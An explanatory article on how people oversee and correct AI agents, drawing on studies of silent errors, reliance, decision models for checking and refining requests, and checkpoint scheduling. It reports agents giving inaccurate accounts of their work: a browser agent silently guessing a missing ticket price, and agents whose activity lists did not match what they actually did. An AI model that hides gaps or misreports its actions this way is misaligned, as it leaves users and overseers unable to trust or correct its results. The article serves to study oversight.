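# Correcting AI agents: how people spot errors, when they should refine a request, and which interfaces help

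## What it means to oversee and correct an agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, before it returns a result. Whoever gives work to an agent must judge the result and correct any errors, which researchers call oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring, or comparing the system's behavior and outputs with some standard, and intervening, or acting when monitoring reveals a risk. They had in mind hospitals and other high-risk settings, where an organization appoints and trains overseers. Someone using a browser agent at home writes the request, uses the answer, and is the only person who will check it.

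In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people an everyday task of this kind to complete with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets if they visited the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent had to find the price of each pass and ticket and do some arithmetic. In six of the twelve completed attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated it instead, and half of the users in those attempts did not notice. The total looks the same whether the prices came from the aquarium's website or from a guess, so to check, the user has to open the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, reasons, sources and screenshots.

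### The correction cycle

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users must "find and define the problem" before they can correct an agent. They first notice that something may be wrong, perhaps because the saving looks too large. Then they work out whether the problem is in the pass price, the youth ticket or the multiplication. Next they decide what to do about it. If they want the agent to fix it, they state the correction in words it can act on. Last, they check the new result, because a second run can fix the youth price and get something else wrong. If that happens, they go through the same steps again.

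People can fail at every stage of correcting an agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people through programming tasks in which a coding agent sometimes delivered faulty code. Some participants never ran a check that could expose the fault. Others ran one and misread the result, and a few recognized the fault but failed to repair it. The kind of check mattered a lot. Asking an agent to look over its work is a generic check because it doesn't target any particular kind of error. Asking it to open the page that lists the youth price is a targeted check because the result would differ if the agent had never found such a page.

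At the decision step the user has six options:

- Accept the result. One Magentic-UI user, who had asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, received five of the six and judged that "probably good enough".
- Refine the request in the same conversation, by adding, removing or rewording something. The agent keeps the earlier exchange to work from, along with any wrong assumption in it.
- Start afresh with a better request. This clears out the wrong assumption, and also whatever the agent had got right.
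- Edit the result by hand. If only the youth price is wrong, looking it up and redoing the sum takes a minute or two.
- Check elsewhere, for instance on the aquarium's own website, and then choose again.
- Give up on the agent, and either do the task unaided or leave it undone.

Pushback is a message telling the agent that it made a mistake or did something unwanted. It often accompanies a refinement, but a user can also push back without saying what should change ("this did not work, fix this", as one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees put it).

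Having an option does not mean that it will work. According to Gaube and colleagues, intervention depends on the overseer understanding enough to see that action is needed and having enough control to carry it out. Two participants in the aquarium task understood that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and they asked for the resident prices. Magentic-UI did not fulfill both requests.

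### Silent errors, visible failures and misdirected answers

The estimated youth price is a silent error, meaning a mistake in a result that looks complete and triggers no warning, failed test or error message. Dissanayake and colleagues included both silent and visible defects in their experiment. Code with a silent defect broke one of the less obvious requirements but passed the automatic checks. Code with a visible defect failed the checks, and a comment beside them revealed the problem. Language models are prone to silent errors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these models can state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. Readers tend to mistake polished writing for reliable information.

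Whether an error is silent depends partly on where it occurs. Programmers can often catch an agent's errors by running tests that somebody has written, but a family using an agent to compare ticket prices has no such tests.

The assumption about where the family lives leads to a different kind of error, a misdirected answer. Such an answer may be accurate, but it addresses a different question or rests on an assumption the user did not make. The aquarium request was underspecified, meaning that it left open choices that affect the result. Besides where the family lives, it left open which ticket price to use, since prices changed from day to day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one would have used the average price, another the maximum, and another only weekend prices. Rechecking the arithmetic will never expose a misdirected answer, because the arithmetic is correct. The user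 has to compare the answer with what they meant and then supply the missing fact.

It is also harder to say who is at fault. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else. This rule is fair for scoring an agent, but it leaves many misdirected answers out of the error count.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Noticing errors is a detection problem, and psychologists have a standard way of describing those. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to model the checking tasks in a test of how well job candidates work with AI. When a result is wrong and the user flags it, that is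 a hit; if the user lets it pass, it is a miss. Flagging a result that was right is a false alarm. Two rates follow:

hit rate *H* = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate *F* = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + right results accepted)

Neither the hit rate (*H*) nor the false-alarm rate (*F*) means much alone, because someone who rejects every result has a rate of 100% for both. The usual measure of skill is therefore *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a rate into its position on a normal curve. *d′* is zero when a user is as likely to doubt a right result as a wrong one.

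In a hypothetical example, an agent returns 100 results, ten of which are wrong. The user doubts six of the wrong results and nine of the right ones, so *H* is 0.6, *F* is 0.1 and *d′* is about 1.5. The user does far better than guessing, yet nine of the fifteen doubts are unfounded. If the agent improves until only one result in 100 is wrong, while *H* and *F* stay the same, about 94 percent of the doubts will be unfounded. The user's skill hasn't changed, so findings about how well people detect a given kind of error have to stay separate from findings about how often a particular system makes that error.

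Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI output, and underreliance is rejecting or redoing a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI advice.

| | User accepts the result | User rejects or redoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Result is right | Appropriate reliance | False alarm: underreliance |
| Result is wrong | Miss: overreliance | Hit: correction can begin |

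The table simplifies by treating noticing and acting as a single event. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the pair of terms to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 distinction between the misuse and disuse of automation, and stress that reliance is a behavior, whatever people feel about the system. A user can have doubts and accept anyway. One participant in the aquarium task saw that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that people using a very accurate system can also score well by accepting everything, without distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones.

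Both mistakes occur in practice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, found that teams passed up correct AI advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped them. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. These percentages are based on different sets of cases, so they don't show which mistake was more common overall. The measure also requires people to have their own answer before they see the AI's, and someone who sends an agent to look up ticket prices usually doesn't have one.

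### Supervising machines and rewording searches

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined what remains for the operator to do once a process plant or flight deck runs automatically. The operator has to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both. Skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner when taking over. Attention fades even sooner. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that people can pay attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.

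A more awkward problem is that a company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is too late to recover, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The agent did much the same when it estimated the missing youth price and gave an answer that didn't show the gap.

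Later research used the term automation bias for people's habit of deferring to an automated recommendation when they could look for evidence themselves. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains through case studies and found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Langer, Lazar and Baum summarize Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as expecting the overseers of high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias and to override or halt the system when necessary. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

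Research on library and database searching addressed the other half of the problem, which is how people say what they want. Retrieval systems around 1980 looked for the document that best matched the query. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) objected in *ASK for Information Retrieval* that this assumes users can specify what they need, when they are searching because they lack that knowledge. They called the user's condition an anomalous state of knowledge. Of the 35 people in their design study, only two had needs for which plain matching seemed suitable, though this was the researchers' intuitive judgment and not the result of a retrieval test. They proposed a system that works through repeated exchanges with the user.

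Bates (1989), in *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, argued that people change both their question and their search terms as they search, because each find gives them new ideas. Some systems already used feedback to improve a query, but they treated the underlying need as fixed. In Bates's account, people collect what they need a bit at a time, as if picking berries. The studies behind this mostly concerned academics, although Bates expected it to hold more widely. Users of agents do behave this way. For example, several Magentic-UI participants added dishes to a food order after seeing the menu. A refinement, which the search literature calls query reformulation, is therefore weak evidence that the agent made a mistake, because the user may have changed their mind.

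*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes two gulfs between a person and a system. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the system accepts, and the gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and the person's judgment of whether it meets the goal. A person works to bridge the first gulf by wording a request and the second by checking the result.

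### What changed with agents

Agents widen the gulf of evaluation because they do so much between the times a person checks on them. Norman illustrated the problem of delay with a refrigerator whose temperature took 24 hours to settle, by which time its owner had forgotten which control they had moved. With agents, delay is part of the appeal because people can do other things while they wait. Eight of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background. Bainbridge's manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, whereas the user of an agent comes back to a finished answer and a long trace.

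The agent also writes the search queries. Someone using an ordinary search engine types a few words, looks at the results and changes the words, and much of the learning Bates described happens in that loop. A parent browsing the aquarium's ticket prices could have noticed that prices change daily and that residents have their own rate, and realized that the question needed a date and a home address. With an agent, the parent states the task once and gets a total. They can still refine the request, but they have to work out from the trace how the agent turned it into searches, and the trace covers only the pages the agent opened. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study complained that agents' citations "force us to go on the same path".

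## Decision models: when checking and refining are worth the effort

Checking an agent's result takes time, even when the result is correct. Researchers use decision models to work out what a sensible user who knew the odds would do, which may differ from what users actually do. The models' answers depend on numbers that most users can only guess.

### The value of a check

A check is worth making when

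chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Catching an error avoids the loss it would have caused, minus the effort of repairing it. Suppose an agent's report has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and catching the error saves 60 minutes after allowing for the repair. A five-minute check that finds 40 percent of errors saves 0.2 × 0.4 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it isn't quite worth making. A five-minute check that finds 80 percent saves 9.6 minutes, nearly twice the time it takes. This is a reason to prefer targeted checks to generic ones, which may take just as long and find fewer errors.

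The rule leaves out false alarms. If the user wrongly doubts one correct result in ten and spends ten minutes on each, false alarms add 0.8 minutes per report, which hardly matters here. With an agent that errs only 2 percent of the time, the better check saves just under one minute, but false alarms take about as much, so the check would not be worthwhile even if it took no time itself.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a formal version of the rule. A worker who hands a task to an AI chooses how much effort *s* to put into checking, and gains, in simplified notation,

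(1 − *p*) × (*B* × *w* − *R*) × *φ*(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

Here *p* is the chance that the AI's output is right, *φ*(*s*) is the chance that effort *s* exposes an error, and *C*(*s*) is the cost of that effort. The middle bracket is the loss avoided. *B* is how much more success is worth to the worker than failure, *w* is the chance that the worker gets the task right when redoing it, and *R* is the cost of redoing it. When *w* is low, catching an error is worth little because the worker probably can't fix it. Huang and colleagues assume that each extra bit of effort finds fewer errors and costs more than the last, so it is often best to stop checking well before being certain.

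The worker either does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking. The same three choices appear in the earlier illustration. Suppose that work done by hand is always right, and that catching an error saves 60 minutes because it avoids a 90-minute loss but requires 30 minutes to redo the report by hand. If the agent's error rate is below about 10 percent, the user should accept the report without checking. Between 10 and 60 percent, the user should use the check that catches 80 percent of errors. Above 60 percent, the user should write the report without reading the agent's version.

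Better agents can therefore lead to more errors getting through. If the agent's error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, the better check saves only 4.8 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. A sensible user stops checking, and the share of reports that go out wrong rises from 4 to 10 percent. The user still benefits, because the expected time lost to checking and errors falls from 13.4 minutes per report to 9, but the person who relies on the report is worse off. Huang and colleagues prove a related result for employers, that a more capable AI can induce workers who check poorly to hand over tasks they would have done better themselves. In the model, this happens because workers bear less of the loss from failure than the employer does, not because they are lazy or biased.

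Huang and colleagues used one clinician from a set of chest X-ray diagnoses to show how the model's inputs could be estimated from real data. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5 percent, taking about a third less time than without it. The model implies that the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors while spending most of the assisted time on checking. That estimate is very fragile, because the gap between 36.8 and 39.5 percent is a single case. Huang and colleagues present it as a demonstration of the method, not a test of the theory.

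There is some evidence that people respond to both the effort of checking and the consequences of an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on running such systems, cites studies in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more noticeable.

### When another attempt is worth it

A user who asks for another attempt has to write the new request, wait for the result and check it, since it may also be wrong. If the user already knows that the first result is wrong, the main alternative is to repair it by hand. If the repair would take 30 minutes and a refinement takes ten minutes to write, run and check, refining first saves time on average when it works more than one time in three. The same threshold applies after a failed refinement, but the failure is a reason to lower the estimated chance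 that another will work.

More often the user only suspects that an answer is wrong. A second attempt then helps only if the user can tell a better answer from a worse one. If two independent attempts each have an 80 percent chance of being right, both are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time, so the choice between them matters in the remaining 32 percent. A user who always recognizes the right one gets a right answer 96 percent of the time, and one who picks correctly three times in four gets one 88 percent of the time. A user who can't tell them apart gets a right answer 80 percent of the time, the same as with a single attempt, despite the extra effort. A user who prefers the more polished answer can do worse than that. Attempts within one conversation may also share a wrong assumption, which makes a second attempt less likely to help.

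Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat repeated refinement as a stopping problem. After each round the output has a score *x* between 0 and 1, and a controller either stops or pays *c* for another round. The value of being at score *x* after round *k* is

*V*ₖ(*x*) = max { *g*(*x*), −*c* + expected *V*ₖ₊₁(*x*′) }

where *g*(*x*) is what an output with that score is worth and *x*′ is the score after one more round. Stopping yields the first quantity and continuing yields the second. Hammar and colleagues ran three small commercial models, Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1, through ten rounds on each of 50 programming tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while cost rose steadily with every round. Low-scoring code also had more to gain from another round than high-scoring code. Under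 those conditions the best policy is to continue until the score passes a threshold.

*Pandora's box*, a puzzle that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s, has the same kind of answer. Someone pays to open boxes one at a time and, on stopping, keeps the best prize. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the puzzle to drawing several answers from a language model. It is best to stop once the average gain from one more answer would no longer exceed its cost. If answers are equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1 and each costs 0.02, that happens when the best score reaches 0.8, after five draws on average. If reading each answer raises the cost to 0.08, the stopping score falls to 0.6, which takes two or three draws on average.

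Both models rely on conditions that may not hold when a person refines a request. In Hammar and colleagues' experiment, a test suite scored every version, giving zero to code that failed, and the program kept the best version so far. A bad round could waste money but could not make the final result worse. A user without such a score may replace a good answer with a worse one without knowing it. The only cost in that experiment was the price of calling the model, between a quarter of a cent and one cent per round. For a person, the time spent reading the result usually matters more than that price.

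### Asking again or reading further

Azzopardi (2011), in *The economics in interactive information retrieval*, had already accounted for the effort of reading by modeling search with production theory, which economists use to study how firms combine labor and capital. A searcher combines queries and reading to find relevant documents, and can often find as many with many queries and little reading as with a few queries and a lot of reading.

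In simulations reported in the University of Glasgow's *Input/output* (2011), the mix of querying and reading that took the least effort depended on the search system. With BM25, a standard method of ranking documents by relevance, the simulated user did best by looking at the first page or so of results and then trying a new query. With Boolean search, which matches terms joined by AND, OR and NOT, the user did best by reading hundreds of documents per query. The first strategy resembles what web searchers do and the second what patent searchers do, so stopping after the first page may be sensible rather than lazy.

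Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, restate the model compactly. A user who issues *Q* queries and reads *A* results for each one gains *Q*^*α* × *A*^*β*, where the exponents *α* and *β* measure how productive querying and reading are. Both are below one in practice, so each extra query or result adds less than the one before. The cheapest way to reach a given gain is to read

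*A* = (*β* × cost of a query) ÷ ((*α* − *β*) × cost of reading one result)

results per query. With illustrative values of 0.6 for *α* and 0.4 for *β*, a query that takes 30 seconds and a result that takes ten, the user should read six results before trying again. If writing a query takes a minute, the figure doubles to twelve.

Azzopardi and colleagues then add feedback in two forms. In the first, the system asks clarifying questions before it searches. Each answer makes the query more productive, so the user needs to answer fewer questions if they are better, and questions that barely improve the query aren't worth the trouble. In the second, the user reads some results, gives feedback, and then reads more results. This is close to refinement, and the model includes the effort of reading after every round. The new term in the gain is (1 + *F*)^*γ*, where *F* is the number of feedback rounds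 per query and *γ* is how productive they are. If *γ* is zero, feedback takes effort without increasing the gain.

Rearranging their solution gives a simple test. When feedback is less productive than a fresh query but more productive than further reading, it pays only if

cost of feedback ÷ cost of a new query < (*γ* − *β*) ÷ (*α* − *β*)

With *γ* at 0.5 and the other values as before, a round of feedback is worthwhile only if it takes less than half the effort of starting again. *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (Aliannejadi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) similarly found in a simulation that once queries took little enough effort, issuing a series of new ones worked better than refining through feedback, even when some of the new queries were poor.

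Azzopardi and colleagues had no user data with which to estimate *α*, *β* or *γ*, and the model describes an average over many sessions. It is also harder to apply to agents. Search users can read one more result at a time, whereas an agent's answer often has to be judged as a whole. A fresh request may take seconds to type, but the user then has to wait for a new run and check a new result. The search models support starting afresh when a new request takes little time and effort, and for agents that total has to include the waiting and checking that follow.

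### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent can reduce the need for correction by asking before it acts, but questions take up the user's time too. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when a program should act on a guess about what its user wants. The program estimates the probability that the user has a certain goal, and the designer assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes: acting or doing nothing when the user has the goal, and acting or doing nothing when they don't.

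Let *h* be the harm of an unwanted action, meaning the value of rightly doing nothing minus the value of wrongly acting. Let *b* be the benefit of a wanted action, meaning the value of rightly acting minus the value of wrongly doing nothing. The program should act when the probability that the user wants the action exceeds *h* ÷ (*h* + *b*). This threshold is one half if an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, and three quarters if it does three times as much harm.

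The agent can also ask the user, which usually does less harm than an unwanted action and somewhat less good than carrying out a wanted one. This creates two thresholds for how likely the user is to want the action. The agent does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The values in this table are illustrative.

| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
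|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With these values, the program should do nothing below a probability of about 0.29, ask between 0.29 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a missed chance to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

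Horvitz built the idea into LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar. Two thresholds on that probability, which users could also set themselves, determined whether LookOut waited, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit. Users could easily close an unwanted appointment form, and LookOut made only one decision per message. An agent that books a trip, however, makes dozens of decisions, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones.

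### Scheduling checks during a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modeled that situation to work out where to put checkpoints, the points at which an agent stops so that the user can inspect the work so far. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) on five tasks: planning travel, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Agents often did something other than what their activity list reported. In one case, the list gave the start date as July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

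Most participants dealt with errors in the same order. They *confirmed* whether the final screenshot matched what they expected. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning. They then *corrected* the agent by telling it how to fix the faulty step, and the agent *redid* the work from there. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. Every trial included confirmation partly because Zhou and colleagues had told people to check every step in the first task and the final result in the other four.

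Participants failed to identify an error in five trials. In two of these, both hotel bookings, it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, people playing Overcooked noticed a problem but missed the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct it later. Two experienced players skipped to the key moments instead of reading from the start. In two of the invoice trials, people downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves.

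Seven of the eight people disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. Six said they still didn't know when to check even when they could interrupt the agent at any time.

#### The model

The model covers a task of *N* steps. After each step, the work is either correct or incorrect. If the work is correct before step *i*, it stays correct with probability *pᵢ*. Once the work is incorrect, it stays incorrect until the user steps in. At each point the scheduler either lets the agent execute the next step or asks the user to verify the work, which is the only way to learn its state.

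Suppose that the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time still to be spent is

*T*[*i*, *j*] = *confirm*(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *E*(*i*, *m*) × [ *diagnose*(*i*+1…*m*) + *correct*(*m*) + *redo*(*m*…*j*) + *V*(*m*−1) ]

with the sum running over every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*. The symbols, slightly simplified from the paper's, mean the following:

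- *confirm*(*j*) is the time the user takes to judge the work at the checkpoint.
- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that all the steps after *i*, up to and including *j*, went right. It is the product of their success probabilities.
- *V*(*j*) is the smallest expected time needed to finish from step *j*, with the best choice of next checkpoint. It equals the minimum of *T*[*j*, *k*] over all later steps *k*, and it is zero once the user has verified the last step.
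- *E*(*i*, *m*) is the probability that the first error is at step *m*: every step from *i*+1 to *m*−1 went right and *m* went wrong.
- *diagnose*(*i*+1…*m*) is the time the user takes to inspect those steps one by one until they reach the error.
- *correct*(*m*) is the time it takes to tell the agent what to change.
- *redo*(*m*…*j*) is the time the agent takes to run steps *m* to *j* again.
- *V*(*m*−1) is the expected time to finish from the last step known to be right. It appears because the second run can fail too.

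The equation omits the time of the agent's first run, which is the same under every schedule.

Trying every set of checkpoints would take too long for a long task, since each additional step doubles the number of sets. Zhou and colleagues instead use dynamic programming, which solves the shortest remaining task first and reuses the answer for longer ones. The algorithm starts at the last step, where a check always takes place, and works backward. For each starting point, it compares the possible next checkpoints and records the one that takes the least time. The comparison leaves out correction time because the user has to explain each error no matter when it is found. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the algorithm runs again on the remaining steps.

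#### A two-step example

In this example, a task has two steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, and correcting an error takes no time.

Once the first step is verified, only the second remains, and the user spends one unit confirming it. With probability 1 − *p* the step is wrong, so the user spends one unit inspecting it, waits one unit for the agent to redo it, and then has to confirm it again. The expected total is therefore *V*(1) = 1 + (1 − *p*) × (2 + *V*(1)), which gives *V*(1) = (3 − 2*p*) ÷ *p*. At *p* = 0.8, that is 1.75 units.

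If the user checks only at the end of the task, an error in step one takes one unit of inspection and two of redoing, after which either step could be wrong again. An error in step two takes two units of inspection and one of redoing, after which only step two could be wrong. Solving the equation gives an expected time of (7 − 5*p* − *p*²) ÷ *p*. If the user also checks after step one, they in effect do the one-step task twice, so the expected time is 2 × (3 − 2*p*) ÷ *p*.

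| Success per step | One check at the end | Extra check after step one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The two schedules take the same effort when *p* is about 0.62, an error rate of about 0.38 per step. Below that error rate, the extra check usually interrupts the user to review correct work.

Earlier checks are more worthwhile in longer tasks, even if the agent is no worse at each step. With the same times and *p* = 0.8, one check at the end is still the fastest schedule for three steps, but only slightly. For four steps, a check after step two cuts the expected time from 6.55 to 5.87. The chance that nothing has gone wrong falls from 64 percent after two steps to 41 percent after four. The longer an early error goes unnoticed, the more time it wastes, because the agent has to redo everything after it.

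### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants, recruited from a university community, supervised a simulated agent in three tasks. Shopping had eight steps with a success rate of 87.5 percent per step, image editing had twelve steps at 91 percent, and Overcooked had sixteen at 93 percent. At those rates, an agent would complete each task without an error about a third of the time. Every participant tried both schedules in all three tasks, and the error occurred at the same point under both. Each also had one further trial without an error.

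The model's checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, a saving of 13.54 percent. The saving was 17 percent in shopping, 16 percent in Overcooked and 7 percent in image editing. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38 percent less time because there was less to look at.

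Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end, and two had no preference. Most disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. One participant wanted frequent checks for something elaborate, such as a trip, but only a final check for groceries. The model does not include that distinction because it is based on time, not the importance of the task.

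This is good evidence that well-placed checks save time when an agent fails often and the user waits while it works. It doesn't show whether they catch more errors, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how many errors people missed under either schedule. Six of every seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Participants tried only one alternative schedule, a single check at the end. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues also tested checks placed at random with various frequencies, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best of these. However, the simulated users followed the same four-stage pattern that the model assumes.

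The study counted all of the agent's running time, which made up 78 percent of the average trial, as the user's time. If people do something else while the agent works, redoing steps takes less of their time, so the model's logic implies that checkpoints should be further apart. Each checkpoint would also interrupt their other work, which the model doesn't account for.

### Where the assumptions fail

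The model requires results to be clearly right or wrong, which the hotel bookings were not and many misdirected answers are not. When a request doesn't specify which ticket price to use, the user may decide what counts as right only after seeing the result. An early checkpoint could still help by revealing the agent's assumption, but the benefit would come from clarifying the request, and the equation doesn't include that benefit.

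A more serious assumption is that users recognize an error whenever they inspect it. The simple rule at the start of this section includes the chance that a check finds the error, but Zhou and colleagues' model in effect sets it to 100 percent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who inspected an agent's trace missed small but important errors, and the same happened in three of the Overcooked trials. Missing an error at a checkpoint is especially harmful in this model because the scheduler marks all the earlier steps as correct, so when a problem shows up later, the user starts looking after the point where it began.

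Users also need to see an agent's steps to diagnose its errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never completed a full task. Many different faults in the code could produce the same visible symptom, so the feedback could not have pinpointed the cause even if people had checked the same output more often.

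The assumption that errors never repair themselves makes checkpoints look more useful than they may be. An agent that runs tests or notices an out-of-stock item can sometimes recover without help, and a user who stops it early spends time on a problem the agent was about to fix. Errors also don't always spread. If an agent gets the youth ticket price wrong, the adult price is still right, and only the final sum needs redoing. But some errors are much worse than lost time. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent. Existing products use permission prompts for this purpose.

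The success rates are out of date. Zhou and colleagues estimated theirs from early runs of agents, and noted that the rates were consistent with benchmarks on which agents got about 30 percent of multi-step tasks right. They also describe GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 as current models, but there are now much stronger ones. This matters because the best checking schedule depends on the success rate. In their calculations for a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step when each step succeeds 70 percent of the time or less. The number of checks falls quickly above 80 percent. At 99 percent, only the final check remains, and an agent would finish the whole task correctly about 85 percent of the time.

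People also give better agents longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task correctly only 37 percent of the time, so intermediate checks could become worthwhile again. It is less clear whether people would do those checks well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all the experimental evidence on oversight it draws on predates agents that work for long stretches.

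## Controlled experiments: do people notice silent errors?

Zhou and colleagues' scheduling model assumes that users recognize an error whenever they inspect it. Researchers can test that assumption by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many people find them. Dissanayake and colleagues did this with programmers, who left the silent error in place in 43 of the 71 tasks that had one.

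### The programming experiment

Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They were 19 to 35 years old, and most described their Python as intermediate. The tasks resembled jobs in a gym's booking system, such as building class rosters. For each task, participants read a brief that listed the requirements, then asked the agent for a function, which it wrote straight into the file. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before they could hand off the work, the code had to pass a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

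The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure, in an order that varied between participants. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before they started the second round. They readily spotted the visible failures but found the silent defects much harder to spot.

| Task | Planted silent defect | What exposes it | Resolved |
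|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | The same tag in upper and lower case | 6 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, even if another has an earlier date | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, even if another is more recent | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
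| Attendance | Drops people from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes | A class that starts just as another ends | 1 of 12 |

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. The researchers also planted the defects themselves, so the result doesn't measure how often a real agent makes such mistakes.

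### Why generic checks fail

In the billing task, the code had to calculate each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. It should have subtracted refunds and ignored cancelled charges, but the faulty code ignored both. For a member with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, it returned $50 instead of zero.

Exposing the defect takes a targeted check, such as testing a charge with an equal refund or reading the lines that handle refunds. Rerunning the example from the brief doesn't test refunds, and asking the agent to check its code doesn't tell it where to look. A test with a cancelled charge gives the right answer, because the code handles cancellations correctly.

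Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test inputs and logged actions to follow each of the 71 tasks through the steps that such a check requires. When a message or action was unclear, they watched video from the participants' smart glasses.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Agent delivered a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
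| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| Participant resolved the defect | 28 |

Participants who went through every stage resolved 26 defects. They resolved the other two without a targeted test, for example by reading and editing the code.

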